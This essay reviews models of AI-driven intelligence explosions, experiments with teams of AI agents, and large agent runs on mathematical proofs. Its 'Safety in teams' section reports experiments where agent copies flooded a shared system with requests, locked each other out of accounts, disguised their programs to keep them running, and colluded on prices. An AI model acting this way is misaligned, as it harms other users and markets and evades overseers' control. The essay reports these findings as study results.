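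1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of success, 10,000 attempts have about a 10 percent chance of producing at least one success, and a million are almost certain to produce one. Many open problems in mathematics fit this case because a computer can check a proof or a counterexample. Searching for a flaw in software fits it too. Choosing a strategy for a company is closer to the case of the poor judge, who can't reliably tell which attempt is best.

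### Shared errors

These formulas assume the attempts are independent, but copies of one model tend to fail at the same things. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a model has a blind spot that makes some problem impossible for it. The chance of success then can't exceed 50 percent, however many copies try.

Shared errors also weaken averaging. If any two estimates have errors with a correlation of ρ, the average of N estimates is as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

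N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

If 10,000 different people made estimates with a correlation of 0.1, their average would be about as good as the average of 10 independent estimates. If 10,000 copies of a model made estimates with a correlation of 0.5, their average would be only about as good as that of two independent estimates, and a million copies would do hardly any better. These correlations are illustrative, but estimates from copies of one model will usually be more correlated than those from a varied group of people.

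Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it for decades. He considers the similarity of copies a severe limitation now, but expects it to become less severe. Developers can retrain copies to think differently, and he thinks AI teams could eventually be more varied than human ones. Shared errors matter less for routine work such as translation, where a thousand copies can finish a thousand documents even if they all mistranslate the same idiom.

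### Kasparov against the World

In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, began a game against "the World", a team of about 50,000 people who voted over the internet on their moves. Each side had a day for each move. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

Nearly all of the voters would have lost quickly if they had played Kasparov alone. Together they made the game so difficult that he said he had never put as much effort into any other. This was due partly to the voting and partly to the analysis behind it. Four young players recommended moves, and one of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, worked with strong players and amateurs who analyzed the position on online forums. For most of the game the voters chose the moves she recommended. The extra people helped by exploring more possibilities, and a few able players decided which were good.

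The match shows that a large group can play far above the level of its typical member and still lose to one exceptional player. It is only a rough guide to human-level AI, because most of the voters were much weaker than Kasparov and he could read their public discussions. A closer comparison would be Kasparov against 50,000 copies of himself, who would have shared his blind spots but could have examined far more lines of play in a day than he could.

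### Copies that improve AI

We have so far assumed that the copies' ability is fixed, but human-level copies could do AI research. They might make the next model more intelligent, or find ways to run more copies on the same chips. If that speeds up research enough, a plateau at human level might not last.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, presents a simple model of this loop. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need 4.5 months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

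If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers and 1.5 months, and the third takes 4.5 papers and just over a month. The doublings keep getting faster, and in the model infinitely many happen within eight months, though in reality physical limits would stop them first.

Progress accelerates if each doubling of software quality takes less than twice as much research as the one before, and slows down if it takes more. Forethought expresses this with r, the number of times software quality doubles each time total research doubles. Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. In the simple model, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, so λ is 1.

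Forethought estimates r by comparing past gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Values below 1 would still allow a burst of progress. If the first doubling took one month and r were 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in just under a year before slowing down.

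Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a more general equation. The group includes Davidson and Eth as well as Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Their equation is

rate of improvement in A = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

where A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labor. The exponent β measures how fast ideas become harder to find. If β were 0, the same amount of labor would always improve the software by the same percentage. The higher β is, the more that percentage falls as the software gets better.

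When AI does all the research, better software supplies proportionally more labor, so E is proportional to A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ ÷ β is greater than 1.

Chan and colleagues average earlier estimates for three fields of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then makes progress 31 percent faster, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. If software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, about the recent rate, then after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

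### The dispute over λ and β

With a λ of 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which means that extra researchers help each other more than they get in the way. The usual economic model allows a λ of at most 1. Naam singles out the assumption of 1.40 because the largest experiments with teams of agents suggest logarithmic returns or worse.

The estimate of 1.40 is weak. It measures research labor by the number of published authors, and it covers years when computing power was also growing fast. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the progress it attributes to researchers may have come from more chips. In two of the three fields, the range of plausible values for r extends below 1.

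But a lower λ would not by itself prevent an explosion. Over a long period of steady growth, the record shows r, the ratio of software's rate of improvement to the growth rate of research labor. The same r can result from more crowding if ideas were depleted less. If λ was really 0.7 and r is still 1.4, then β must have been about 0.5.

| λ | β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
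|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 24% shorter | 17 months |
| 0.70 | 0.51 | 13% shorter | 32 months |
| 0.70 | 1.01 | 24% longer | Never |

The middle row describes a slower explosion. Software would have to become more than 100,000 times better before progress was ten times as fast, compared with about 360 times better in the top row, so physical limits are more likely to interrupt the slower explosion.

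The bottom row shows what would happen if ideas are as hard to find as Chan and colleagues estimate and copies crowd each other more than human researchers did. Copies could easily crowd each other more if they share the same blind spots and propose the same experiments. Experiments with agents are therefore most useful for showing whether copies crowd each other more or less than the human researchers whose work the estimates are based on.

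For β, skeptics mostly rely on the history of research. Thorstad thinks replacing human researchers with AI would not help, because the problem is difficult no matter who works on it. Thorstad cites the eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research reported in Bloom and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020).

Ideas can get much harder to find without getting harder fast enough to prevent an explosion. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled just over four times. That makes r about 5, far above the dividing line. If chips had been able to design their successors, and twice the density had meant twice the research, the loop would have accelerated. This figure overstates r for labor alone, because it is based on total research spending, which includes equipment.

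The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas were more skeptical in November 2026. Using a model of AI research, they found that AI progress has sped up, but that each further unit of progress takes more research spending. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. Chan and colleagues agree that ideas get harder to find, since their β is above zero, but the two groups disagree about whether better AI makes up for it.

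### How strong the loop is now

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He calls the calibration tentative and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026) multiplies the effects around the loop, which is one way to understand such an estimate. If 1 percent better AI increases useful research by 0.5 percent, and 1 percent more research improves AI by 0.4 percent, then an initial gain of 1 percent returns as only 0.2 percent (0.5 × 0.4). The loop would have to be five times stronger to sustain itself. Wu roughly calculates that present loops are also too weak, though they appear to be getting stronger.

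Part of Naam's evidence is that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If tokens were the only cause, the exponent would be about 0.1, and doubling the number of experiments would take over a thousand times as many tokens. But a company also needs more chips to run many more experiments, however much its agents write. The 1.6-fold figure may therefore reflect the supply of chips more than the agents. It also leaves out any improvement in the quality of the experiments.

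Naam and Wu estimate the loop as it is today, with people still doing part of the research. Chan and colleagues ask what would happen after AI had taken over all of it. Both could be right, because the last few tasks that only people can do limit how fast the whole process can go. By Amdahl's law, if people still had to do 5 percent of research at their usual speed, progress could be at most 20 times as fast. Automating that 5 percent would remove this limit.

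Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (GovAI, October 2026) models automation directly. In this model, an explosion requires AI to take over research tasks quickly and to learn to do them with less computation, and fast progress on one doesn't make up for slow progress on the other. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of the simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other parameters combined.

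Experiments may be a harder limit than labor. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models. If researchers can learn enough from small experiments, copies could run many more of these on the same chips. Nobody outside the leading companies has the data to settle this.

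### The time each round takes

The equation that Chan and colleagues use assumes that every improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examines what happens without that assumption. He concentrates on the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop.

Ord gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster computers, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. After four years they would have completed infinitely many doublings. This happens only because the time per doubling shrinks toward zero. If each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into a year, and growth can't become infinite however large each gain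 is.

Finite growth can still be enormous. Suppose each round takes three months, about as long as a large training run. If software improves by a factor of 2 in the first round, 4 in the second, 16 in the third and 256 in the fourth, it will be 32,768 times better after a year. A minimum generation time makes this kind of growth more likely to end early, but doesn't rule it out.

Ord doesn't estimate λ or β. He allows any λ up to 1 and any β above zero, and shows that the result also depends on the form of the equation. In an older, skeptical model from the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, a machine's intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, so it rises only slightly faster than a straight line. The post treats this as plausible because chess programs get diminishing returns from extra computation.

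Ord considers a case in which each AI researcher contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A, the number of AI researchers. Their total output is then A × log A, and growth is faster than exponential. The skeptical model has a similar logarithm but a very different result because it leaves out the growing number of researchers, which is the advantage that copying provides.

### Whether a plateau would last

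A true ceiling would stop the loop from producing more intelligent minds, but it would not immediately stop the copies from finding ways to run existing minds on less computing power. The simple model in Forethought's report contains only this second kind of progress, since its AI researchers never get better at writing papers. Ord calls this a labor explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. Under a ceiling, it could turn a million human-level copies into a billion on the same chips, if the software could be made a thousand times more efficient.

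A plateau is much less likely to last if it comes from slow research. How fast extra copies could end it depends partly on how many there are. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can produce about 10 trillion tokens a day. If a day of research takes 500,000 tokens, that would be the equivalent of 20 million researchers. But OpenAI's agents cost $70 an hour in October, which at $25 per million tokens would buy about 22 million tokens in an eight-hour day. If a day of research takes that many, the chips could support the equivalent of only about 450,000 researchers.

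Suppose the next doubling of software quality would take 2,000 human researchers ten years. Let λ be 0.5 and β be 0.71, so that r is about 0.7 and the loop slows down over time. If 20 million copies replaced the 2,000 people, progress would at first be 100 times as fast, and the next doubling would take about five weeks. Software would become a thousand times better in a little over two years. With 450,000 copies, progress would at first be 15 times as fast, and the same thousandfold improvement would take about 14 years, compared with more than a century for the 2,000 people.

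So even a loop far too weak for an explosion could end a plateau if a shortage of researchers had caused it. Extra copies would help much less if the plateau came from a shortage of chips for experiments, or of new data that only slow work in the physical world can provide. They would not help at all if governments had banned the research and could enforce the ban.

If progress stopped, people would not know at first whether AI had reached a ceiling or a plateau. One way to find out would be to have the copies work on AI research. If millions of them had enough chips for their experiments and still could not produce a more intelligent model after many years, there would be much better evidence for a ceiling than there is now.

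## Experiments with teams of AI agents

A team of agents uses more computation than one agent, and that may be the only reason it does better. In 2025 Anthropic's research tool, in which several copies of Claude divide up a question, did 90 percent better than a single Claude on one of the company's internal tests. It also used 3.75 times as many tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025). To measure what teamwork adds, experimenters have to compare a team with the same number of agents working separately, or with one agent that gets as much computation as the whole team.

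### Teams that share discoveries

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, reports the most detailed comparison of this kind. The researchers gave identical agents the same job and a shared folder where they could post messages, results and failed ideas. No agent had a fixed role or authority over the others. The researchers compared each team's result with the best result from the same number of agents working separately, each with the same resources as a team member.

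The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 small video games with six to ten levels each. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules, the goal and what each control does. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working alone, completed a game in fewer than 1 percent of attempts. Teams of five agents did so in 8.0 percent of attempts, compared with 2.2 percent for the best of five agents working separately. It would take 33 separate agents to match a team of five.

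| Task | Model | Team size | Best separate agent | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, games completed | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, games completed | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| Packing shapes, 3 hours | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 0.883 | 0.945 |
| Packing shapes, up to 72 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 0.893 | 0.922 |
| Shrinking a digit reader, 96 hours | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 3,160 bytes | 1,957 bytes |
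| Terminal-Bench 2.0, tasks completed | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 62.4% | 60.7% |

In the packing task, agents write a program that fits irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle, and the score is the share of the rectangle that the pieces fill. In the compression task, they build the smallest program that recognizes handwritten digits with at least 99.4 percent accuracy. The smallest human solution the group knew of takes 2,461 bytes. The team's program was a fifth smaller, while none of the separate agents got down to 2,461 bytes.

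The logs of the three-hour packing run show how the agents built on each other's work. One agent suggested placing each piece where it would touch the most filled squares, but its version was slow and barely raised the score. A second agent read the message, rewrote the method from scratch and made it fast enough to try every orientation of each piece. A third then also counted contact with the walls of the box. No agent working alone did as well in the same time, although the best of them also tried the contact idea.

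Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. Suppose a job consists of ten steps, each of which takes an agent an hour on average to find, with the same chance of success at every moment. One agent needs ten hours on average. If five agents work separately, one of them has to find all ten steps, and the fastest takes about 6.6 hours on average. If they share each step as soon as one of them finds it, each step takes about 12 minutes on average, and the team finishes in about two hours. With a five-hour deadline, the team would almost always finish, while at least one of the five separate agents would finish only 15 percent of the time.

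The model assumes that agents can tell whether a step is a real improvement, and that they keep trying different things after sharing it. If all five agents try the same next idea, the team is no faster than one agent. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, violates the first assumption because the official check runs only after the agents have stopped. Teams of two did slightly worse on it than the better of two separate agents. The group ran each task only twice with a team, so the gap may be due to luck, but there is no sign that teams have an advantage.

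The strongest evidence for new ability comes from one of the games, LP85. Sonnet 4.6 never completed it in 64 attempts alone, but teams of five completed it in 65 percent of their attempts. A single agent given five times the usual number of moves, as many as a whole team had, still succeeded no more than 10 percent of the time on any level. However, when five agents had to share the moves normally allowed to one, they made no progress after the first level and did worse than a single agent with the same total.

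These results are impressive, but they come from a few tasks. Teams of five completed only four of the 25 games at least once, so those four account for the whole gain in completed games. Teams also wrote nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents, though separate agents needed more tokens than teams did to reach the same success rate. The longer packing test included only two teams of four, and the packing scores compare the best run from each side, so they are sensitive to luck.

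### Closer results at equal cost

Other experiments have found much smaller gains. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) used a machine-learning task in which agents classify the points of a network. One agent working for 12 hours scored 52.7 on average, barely more than its 52.0 after six. A team of two working for six hours, which is the same number of agent-hours, scored 57.4. But the better of two agents working separately scored 57.6, so nearly all the gain came from having a second attempt.

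Teams did outscore separate agents on larger budgets. With 120 agent-hours, the best of ten teams of two scored 75.5, while the best of 20 separate agents scored 71.4. However, that comparison uses every available team run, and curves fitted to the data put the separate agents slightly ahead. The six-hour scores also come from agents that expected to have 12 hours and may have paced themselves for that, so the scores may understate what an agent given six hours could do.

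Fixed roles seem to add little on short tasks. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a team that passed work from one specialist to the next with a single agent on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. With equal computation, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Even when the team had two to three times as much computation, both completed 73.9 percent of the tasks. These tasks are short and one agent can often complete them alone, so a team has few discoveries to share.

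Checking matters more when several agents change the same plan. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), six agents planned routes for robots on two floors of a building. Their final plans were about 5 percent better than a single agent's, and the median run finished about ten minutes sooner. The team met both of the experiment's quality thresholds in 19 runs, compared with 9 for the single agent. But in ten runs without the step that corrects the agents' proposals, the team never produced a safe plan. Six agents do more work per minute than one, so the comparison is better evidence about speed than about efficiency.

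### When a single agent is already good

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, is the main reason to expect little from teams of highly capable agents. It tested 180 combinations of model, task and team design, with equal token budgets. Teams with a coordinator did 81 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. But every team design did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent on a planning task in which each step depends on the last.

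The study's most quoted result is that once a single agent succeeds at about 45 percent of a set of tasks, adding more agents helps little and can do harm, as the online summary *Stop Blindly Building AI Swarms* explains. An agent that succeeds at nine tasks out of ten can gain at most one more success, but it still has to use tokens to read messages, and another agent's mistake may lead it to abandon a right answer.

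Later results mostly fit this pattern, at least where the outcome is a success rate. Sonnet 4.6 gained enormously from teamwork on games it almost never completed alone. On Terminal-Bench, where a single agent succeeded 53 percent of the time, it gained nothing over separate attempts. The ALFWorld agents tied at 74 percent. But teamwork did not cause losses as large as those in the 2025 planning task in any of these tests. The threshold is best treated as a rough guide, since a task's difficulty, the way it divides and the quality of the feedback all vary together.

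Developers have since begun training models to cooperate. Noam Brown, who works on this at OpenAI, said that earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and rewards them for reaching goals together.

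This training has not clearly overturned the 2025 finding. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), one agent acts as chief executive and hires others, and the system is trained with rewards for the whole group's result. On 49 open-ended research and engineering problems lasting up to 12 hours, the best organization overtook a single agent after about 24 minutes, but the final differences were small. The organization that could hire eight agents finished slightly below the single agent.

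Teams of OpenAI's Sol agents did better. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), a lead agent with four or five workers beat a single agent at writing software, though at a substantially higher cost. The gains were largest on the easier tasks, the reverse of what the 45 percent threshold would suggest. This doesn't refute the threshold, because the teams were free to spend more. A proper test would compare teams with separate agents at equal cost, using a cooperative model and tasks at which it already succeeds more than half the time.

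Some of the improvement in coordination is real. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build an online fantasy game. In the largest teams, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared program and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few of the changes became part of it, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts by rarely editing their teammates' files. Only the newest model in the test, Sonnet 5, both shared files and got most of its changes accepted. All the games were bad, so better coordination didn't make up for the agents' poor taste.

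### From ten agents to a hundred

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, contains the largest controlled comparison with published results. It compares a single agent with teams of 10, 30 and 100. Understanding AI reports that most of the improvement came from going from one agent to ten, and that adding more agents helped much less. After two hours, the team of 100 was far ahead of the teams of 10 and 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

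On this evidence, going from 10 agents to 100 mostly makes the work faster. However, the test may have limited the scores. If 10 agents can eventually complete nearly all of a test, 100 can't score much higher, even if they could do more on a harder problem. The comparison also covers only one model.

The "ultra" setting of GPT-5.6 coordinates several agents working in parallel on parts of a job, and OpenAI presents it as a way to finish complex tasks faster. Toby Ord estimates that λ, the exponent for returns to parallel work, is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents. He notes that this is about what economists find for human teams.

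Ord borrows the economists' approach, which compares the time saved by using a larger group with the increase in total labor. λ is the logarithm of the speedup divided by the logarithm of the number of workers. For example, if one agent takes 10 hours to reach a result and ten agents take 2.5 hours, the speedup is 4 and λ is about 0.6. The ten agents use 25 agent-hours in total, compared with 10 for the single agent. Ord's range implies that 10 agents work about 3 to 5 times as fast as one, and 100 agents about 10 to 25 times as fast.

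This is at most half the λ of 1.40 that Chan and colleagues used in their model of an intelligence explosion, though a lower λ alone would not rule out an explosion. The figure describes one family of models, and λ probably varies from task to task. Understanding AI suggests that λ could be higher for AI research, which involves long projects whose progress can be checked, the conditions in which the Microsoft and Berkeley teams did best.

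### Naam's reading

Naam is more pessimistic. He accepts that many agents can solve many problems faster, but he argues that adding agents does little to help AI solve harder problems. He thinks the clearest data on larger teams show returns that are logarithmic, or even weaker, with each tenfold increase in agents adding less than the one before. Returns that weak could not sustain an intelligence explosion if each doubling of software efficiency took a fixed percentage more research than the last.

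The Opus 5.5 results support Naam's view. If returns were logarithmic, going from 10 agents to 100 would have improved the final score as much as going from one to 10, but it improved the score much less. The Sol coding results also fit his view, since the teams gained least on the hardest tasks. The game results don't, because teams of five had 67 percent more agents than teams of three and completed 74 percent more games, which is slightly better than proportional. But results from such small teams are weak evidence about a thousand agents, and Park and colleagues think returns may diminish beyond five.

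A bigger problem with Naam's comparison is that a test score and a rate of progress are different quantities. Suppose a single agent's score rises by five points each time its working time doubles, and λ is 0.5. A hundred agents then do in one hour what one agent would do in ten, which raises the score by about 17 points. Ten thousand agents do the work of 100 hours, which raises it by about 33, and a million do the work of 1,000 hours, which raises it by about 50. Each hundredfold increase in agents adds the same 17 points, so the score shows logarithmic returns. But each increase also makes the work go ten times as fast, and the models of an intelligence explosion use that speed.

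So Naam's logarithmic curves and Ord's estimate could both correctly describe the same team. Naam's argument is stronger where scores stop rising, because working faster doesn't help once a model has reached the hardest problem it can solve. He also argues that AI research will need conceptual breakthroughs, and that extra agents are poor at producing them. This is plausible but hard to test with benchmarks whose answers are already known.

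Results depend heavily on the kind of problem. In another of Anthropic's experiments, this one on software security, 45 agents running Mythos Preview looked for weaknesses in 15 open-source programs, discussed them on a forum and reviewed each other's findings. They found 266 weaknesses using 27 million tokens, at a roughly constant rate. Agents working separately, each assigned to one part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. Much of the difference came from the team being free to search outside the areas assigned to the separate agents, where it made about half of its findings. Within those areas, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in cost per weakness found.

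The two groups shared only 12 findings, so each found weaknesses the other missed. Searching for flaws is much like doing many separate small jobs, where one agent's failure doesn't hold up the others. Diminishing returns should set in much later in such a search than on one hard problem, perhaps only when few flaws remain.

### Safety in teams

A team can make worse decisions than a single agent, even if every member runs the same model, because groups tend to overlook information that only one member has. Anthropic gave four agents facts about a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew supported the wrong choice, so they could identify the right one only by using facts that just one agent knew. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost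 every time. A similar group might ignore a warning from one agent that notices a danger the others have missed.

Other problems can arise when agents serve different users. An agent working for one user gains by taking more of a shared resource, while the resulting harm is spread across all the users. A single agent serving everyone has a reason to take all of that harm into account.

Anthropic saw an extreme case when agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. Each agent kept requesting a turn, up to 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests while the system accepted 117 jobs. Nobody had told them to cause trouble. Because they were so similar, they all adopted the same tactic at once, which turned minor bad behavior into a failure of the whole system.

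Copies of the same model don't automatically side with each other, either. In a third experiment, Anthropic had three copies each rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The copies soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out of accounts and disguised their own programs to keep them running. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of these conflicts ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never ended.

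But copies can also cooperate when people would prefer that they didn't. When three to eight agents competed as sellers and had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching each other's listings. All of these experiments are small simulations, and they don't show how often this behavior occurs in ordinary use. But they make it unsafe to predict how a thousand copies would behave from tests of one.

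### Speed, ability and much larger teams

Whether a team gains speed or ability depends partly on how long a single agent may work. In the ten-step example, five agents working together only find the same steps sooner if there is no deadline, but with a five-hour deadline they can do a job that one agent almost never could. Many contests have such deadlines. For example, a defender who repairs a flaw in a week is safe from an attacker who needs two weeks to exploit it, but not from a team that needs a day.

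LP85 is evidence that teamwork adds more than speed, because one agent failed even with as many moves as the whole team. But that was only five times the usual number, and nobody has shown that an agent with a thousand times as many would fail. Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on these games. Teamwork gave an older model part of an ability that a newer one has alone, which could matter a great deal if a plateau prevented newer models from appearing.

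The experiments are a poor basis for predicting what a million agents would do, because the largest comparison has only 100. If Ord's range held at that scale, a million agents working on one problem would progress between 1,000 and 16,000 times as fast as one. If agents beyond the first hundred added nothing, they would progress only 10 to 25 times as fast. The data are compatible with both possibilities.

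The higher figures are doubtful for a single hard problem because the copies are similar to one another. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of the program. When another group of agents was free to choose something impressive to build, more than half built one of the same two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. If a million agents behaved like a thousand distinct ones, they would make discoveries no faster than a thousand.

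The limit also rises as models improve. Sonnet 5 could share work in groups where Sonnet 4.6 mostly produced conflicts. This supports Trammell's view that the ability to use many researchers at once is a technology that has to advance. Brown doesn't expect agents working in parallel to make AI research a hundred times faster any time soon, but he doesn't rule out a threefold speedup.

Results from small teams can be extrapolated much further when each agent has a separate job, such as searching a different program for flaws or writing to a different person. Total output should then grow almost in proportion to the number of agents until they run short of chips, programs to search or people to write to.

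## Large groups of agents at work

In 2026 OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem, a group a hundred times larger than any in the published comparisons of team size. Groups this large provide the most direct evidence of what many copies of an AI can achieve. But the companies that ran them were trying to finish a task rather than test a theory, so they produced little evidence of how a smaller group would have done.

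### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. They apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as a continuous substance, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. A breakdown would have to overcome viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, which tends to smooth the motion out. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

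OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on September 8, 2026, settles the problem. An internal model proved that a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can create a vortex that shrinks, stretches and spins ever faster until its speed becomes infinite, while its energy stays finite.

OpenAI began on September 1 with all the open Millennium problems and a few easier ones. It divided the agents into groups whose members could message each other, and asked some groups to prove that smooth flow never breaks down and others to prove that it can. Nearly 100 agents first solved a similar problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

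If all 10,000 agents had worked the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about 100 years of nonstop work by one agent. A single agent would probably have needed less time to get as far, because agents in a group duplicate some of each other's work. If λ, the exponent for returns to parallel work, was 0.5, the group progressed 100 times as fast as one agent, and a single agent would have needed about a year. If λ was 0.7, the group progressed 631 times as fast, and a single agent would have needed a little over six years.

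Both figures are probably too high, since many of the agents joined partway through. If the group was at full size only for the last 38 hours, after the Euler result, the figures fall to about five months and a little under three years. The calculation also assumes that one agent could keep making progress on one problem for that long, which nobody has tested.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and sent 2.7 million messages. If the group of 10,000 did all of this, the average agent wrote about 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. The agents therefore worked mostly alone, each sending about three messages an hour. The programmer Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million. This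 is over six times the prize, which OpenAI does not intend to claim.

According to Understanding AI, Noam Brown credits the success mainly to a very powerful new model, and less than 10 percent to the use of many agents. He has no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents and thinks 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI has not tested this because running thousands of agents is expensive.

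Brown's guess is compatible with Ord's estimate of λ. A tenth as many agents would take 3.2 times as long if λ is 0.5 and five times as long if it is 0.7, so 1,000 agents would have needed about 12 to 18 days. An extra week or two hardly matters for a question that had been open for 90 years, but it could matter a great deal in a contest between rivals. If Brown meant that 1,000 agents would have been nearly as fast, however, then the additional 9,000 contributed almost nothing and λ was close to zero at that scale.

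It is hard to divide the credit between the model's ability and the number of agents, because each multiplies the effect of the other. If a model can't find the key idea, ten thousand copies of it might search forever, and even a model that can find it might take years working as a single copy.

OpenAI's staff also helped the agents. They used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others, and the group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance. They also replaced the model with a better-trained version during the run. We therefore can't tell how much of the result was due to the number of agents rather than to the better model, the Euler solution or human guidance. To find out, OpenAI would have to run the same model with the same hints and fewer agents.

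According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard of his progress with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and then adopted a method they were using, which OpenAI denies. On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the breakdown can happen with no outside force. Terence Tao describes the result in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026). It is stronger than OpenAI's result and came 11 weeks later. This suggests that able people working with AI can sometimes do as well as an enormous group of agents. However, the two had started before September, and by November they could study OpenAI's proof.

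### Two long proofs

Some mathematical work is much easier to divide. Before a computer can check a proof, someone has to rewrite it in a formal language such as Lean, where every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A long proof contains thousands of smaller claims, called lemmas. Once a team has stated the lemmas precisely, agents can prove them in parallel, because an agent using another lemma needs only its statement, not its proof. The computer then checks each proof, so agents don't have to trust each other's judgment.

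In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports that dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days.

The company Axiom Math took on a longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of finite symmetries, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers, and the human proof that the list of them is complete runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. The agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them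 minor.

People had been much slower at this kind of work. Georges Gonthier and colleagues finished a computer-checked proof of the odd order theorem in 2012, after six years of work. The theorem is an early part of the classification, and its original proof fills 255 pages. The number of agents explains only part of the difference in speed. Each agent also works faster than a person, and Gonthier's team had to build much of the basic algebra that later projects could reuse.

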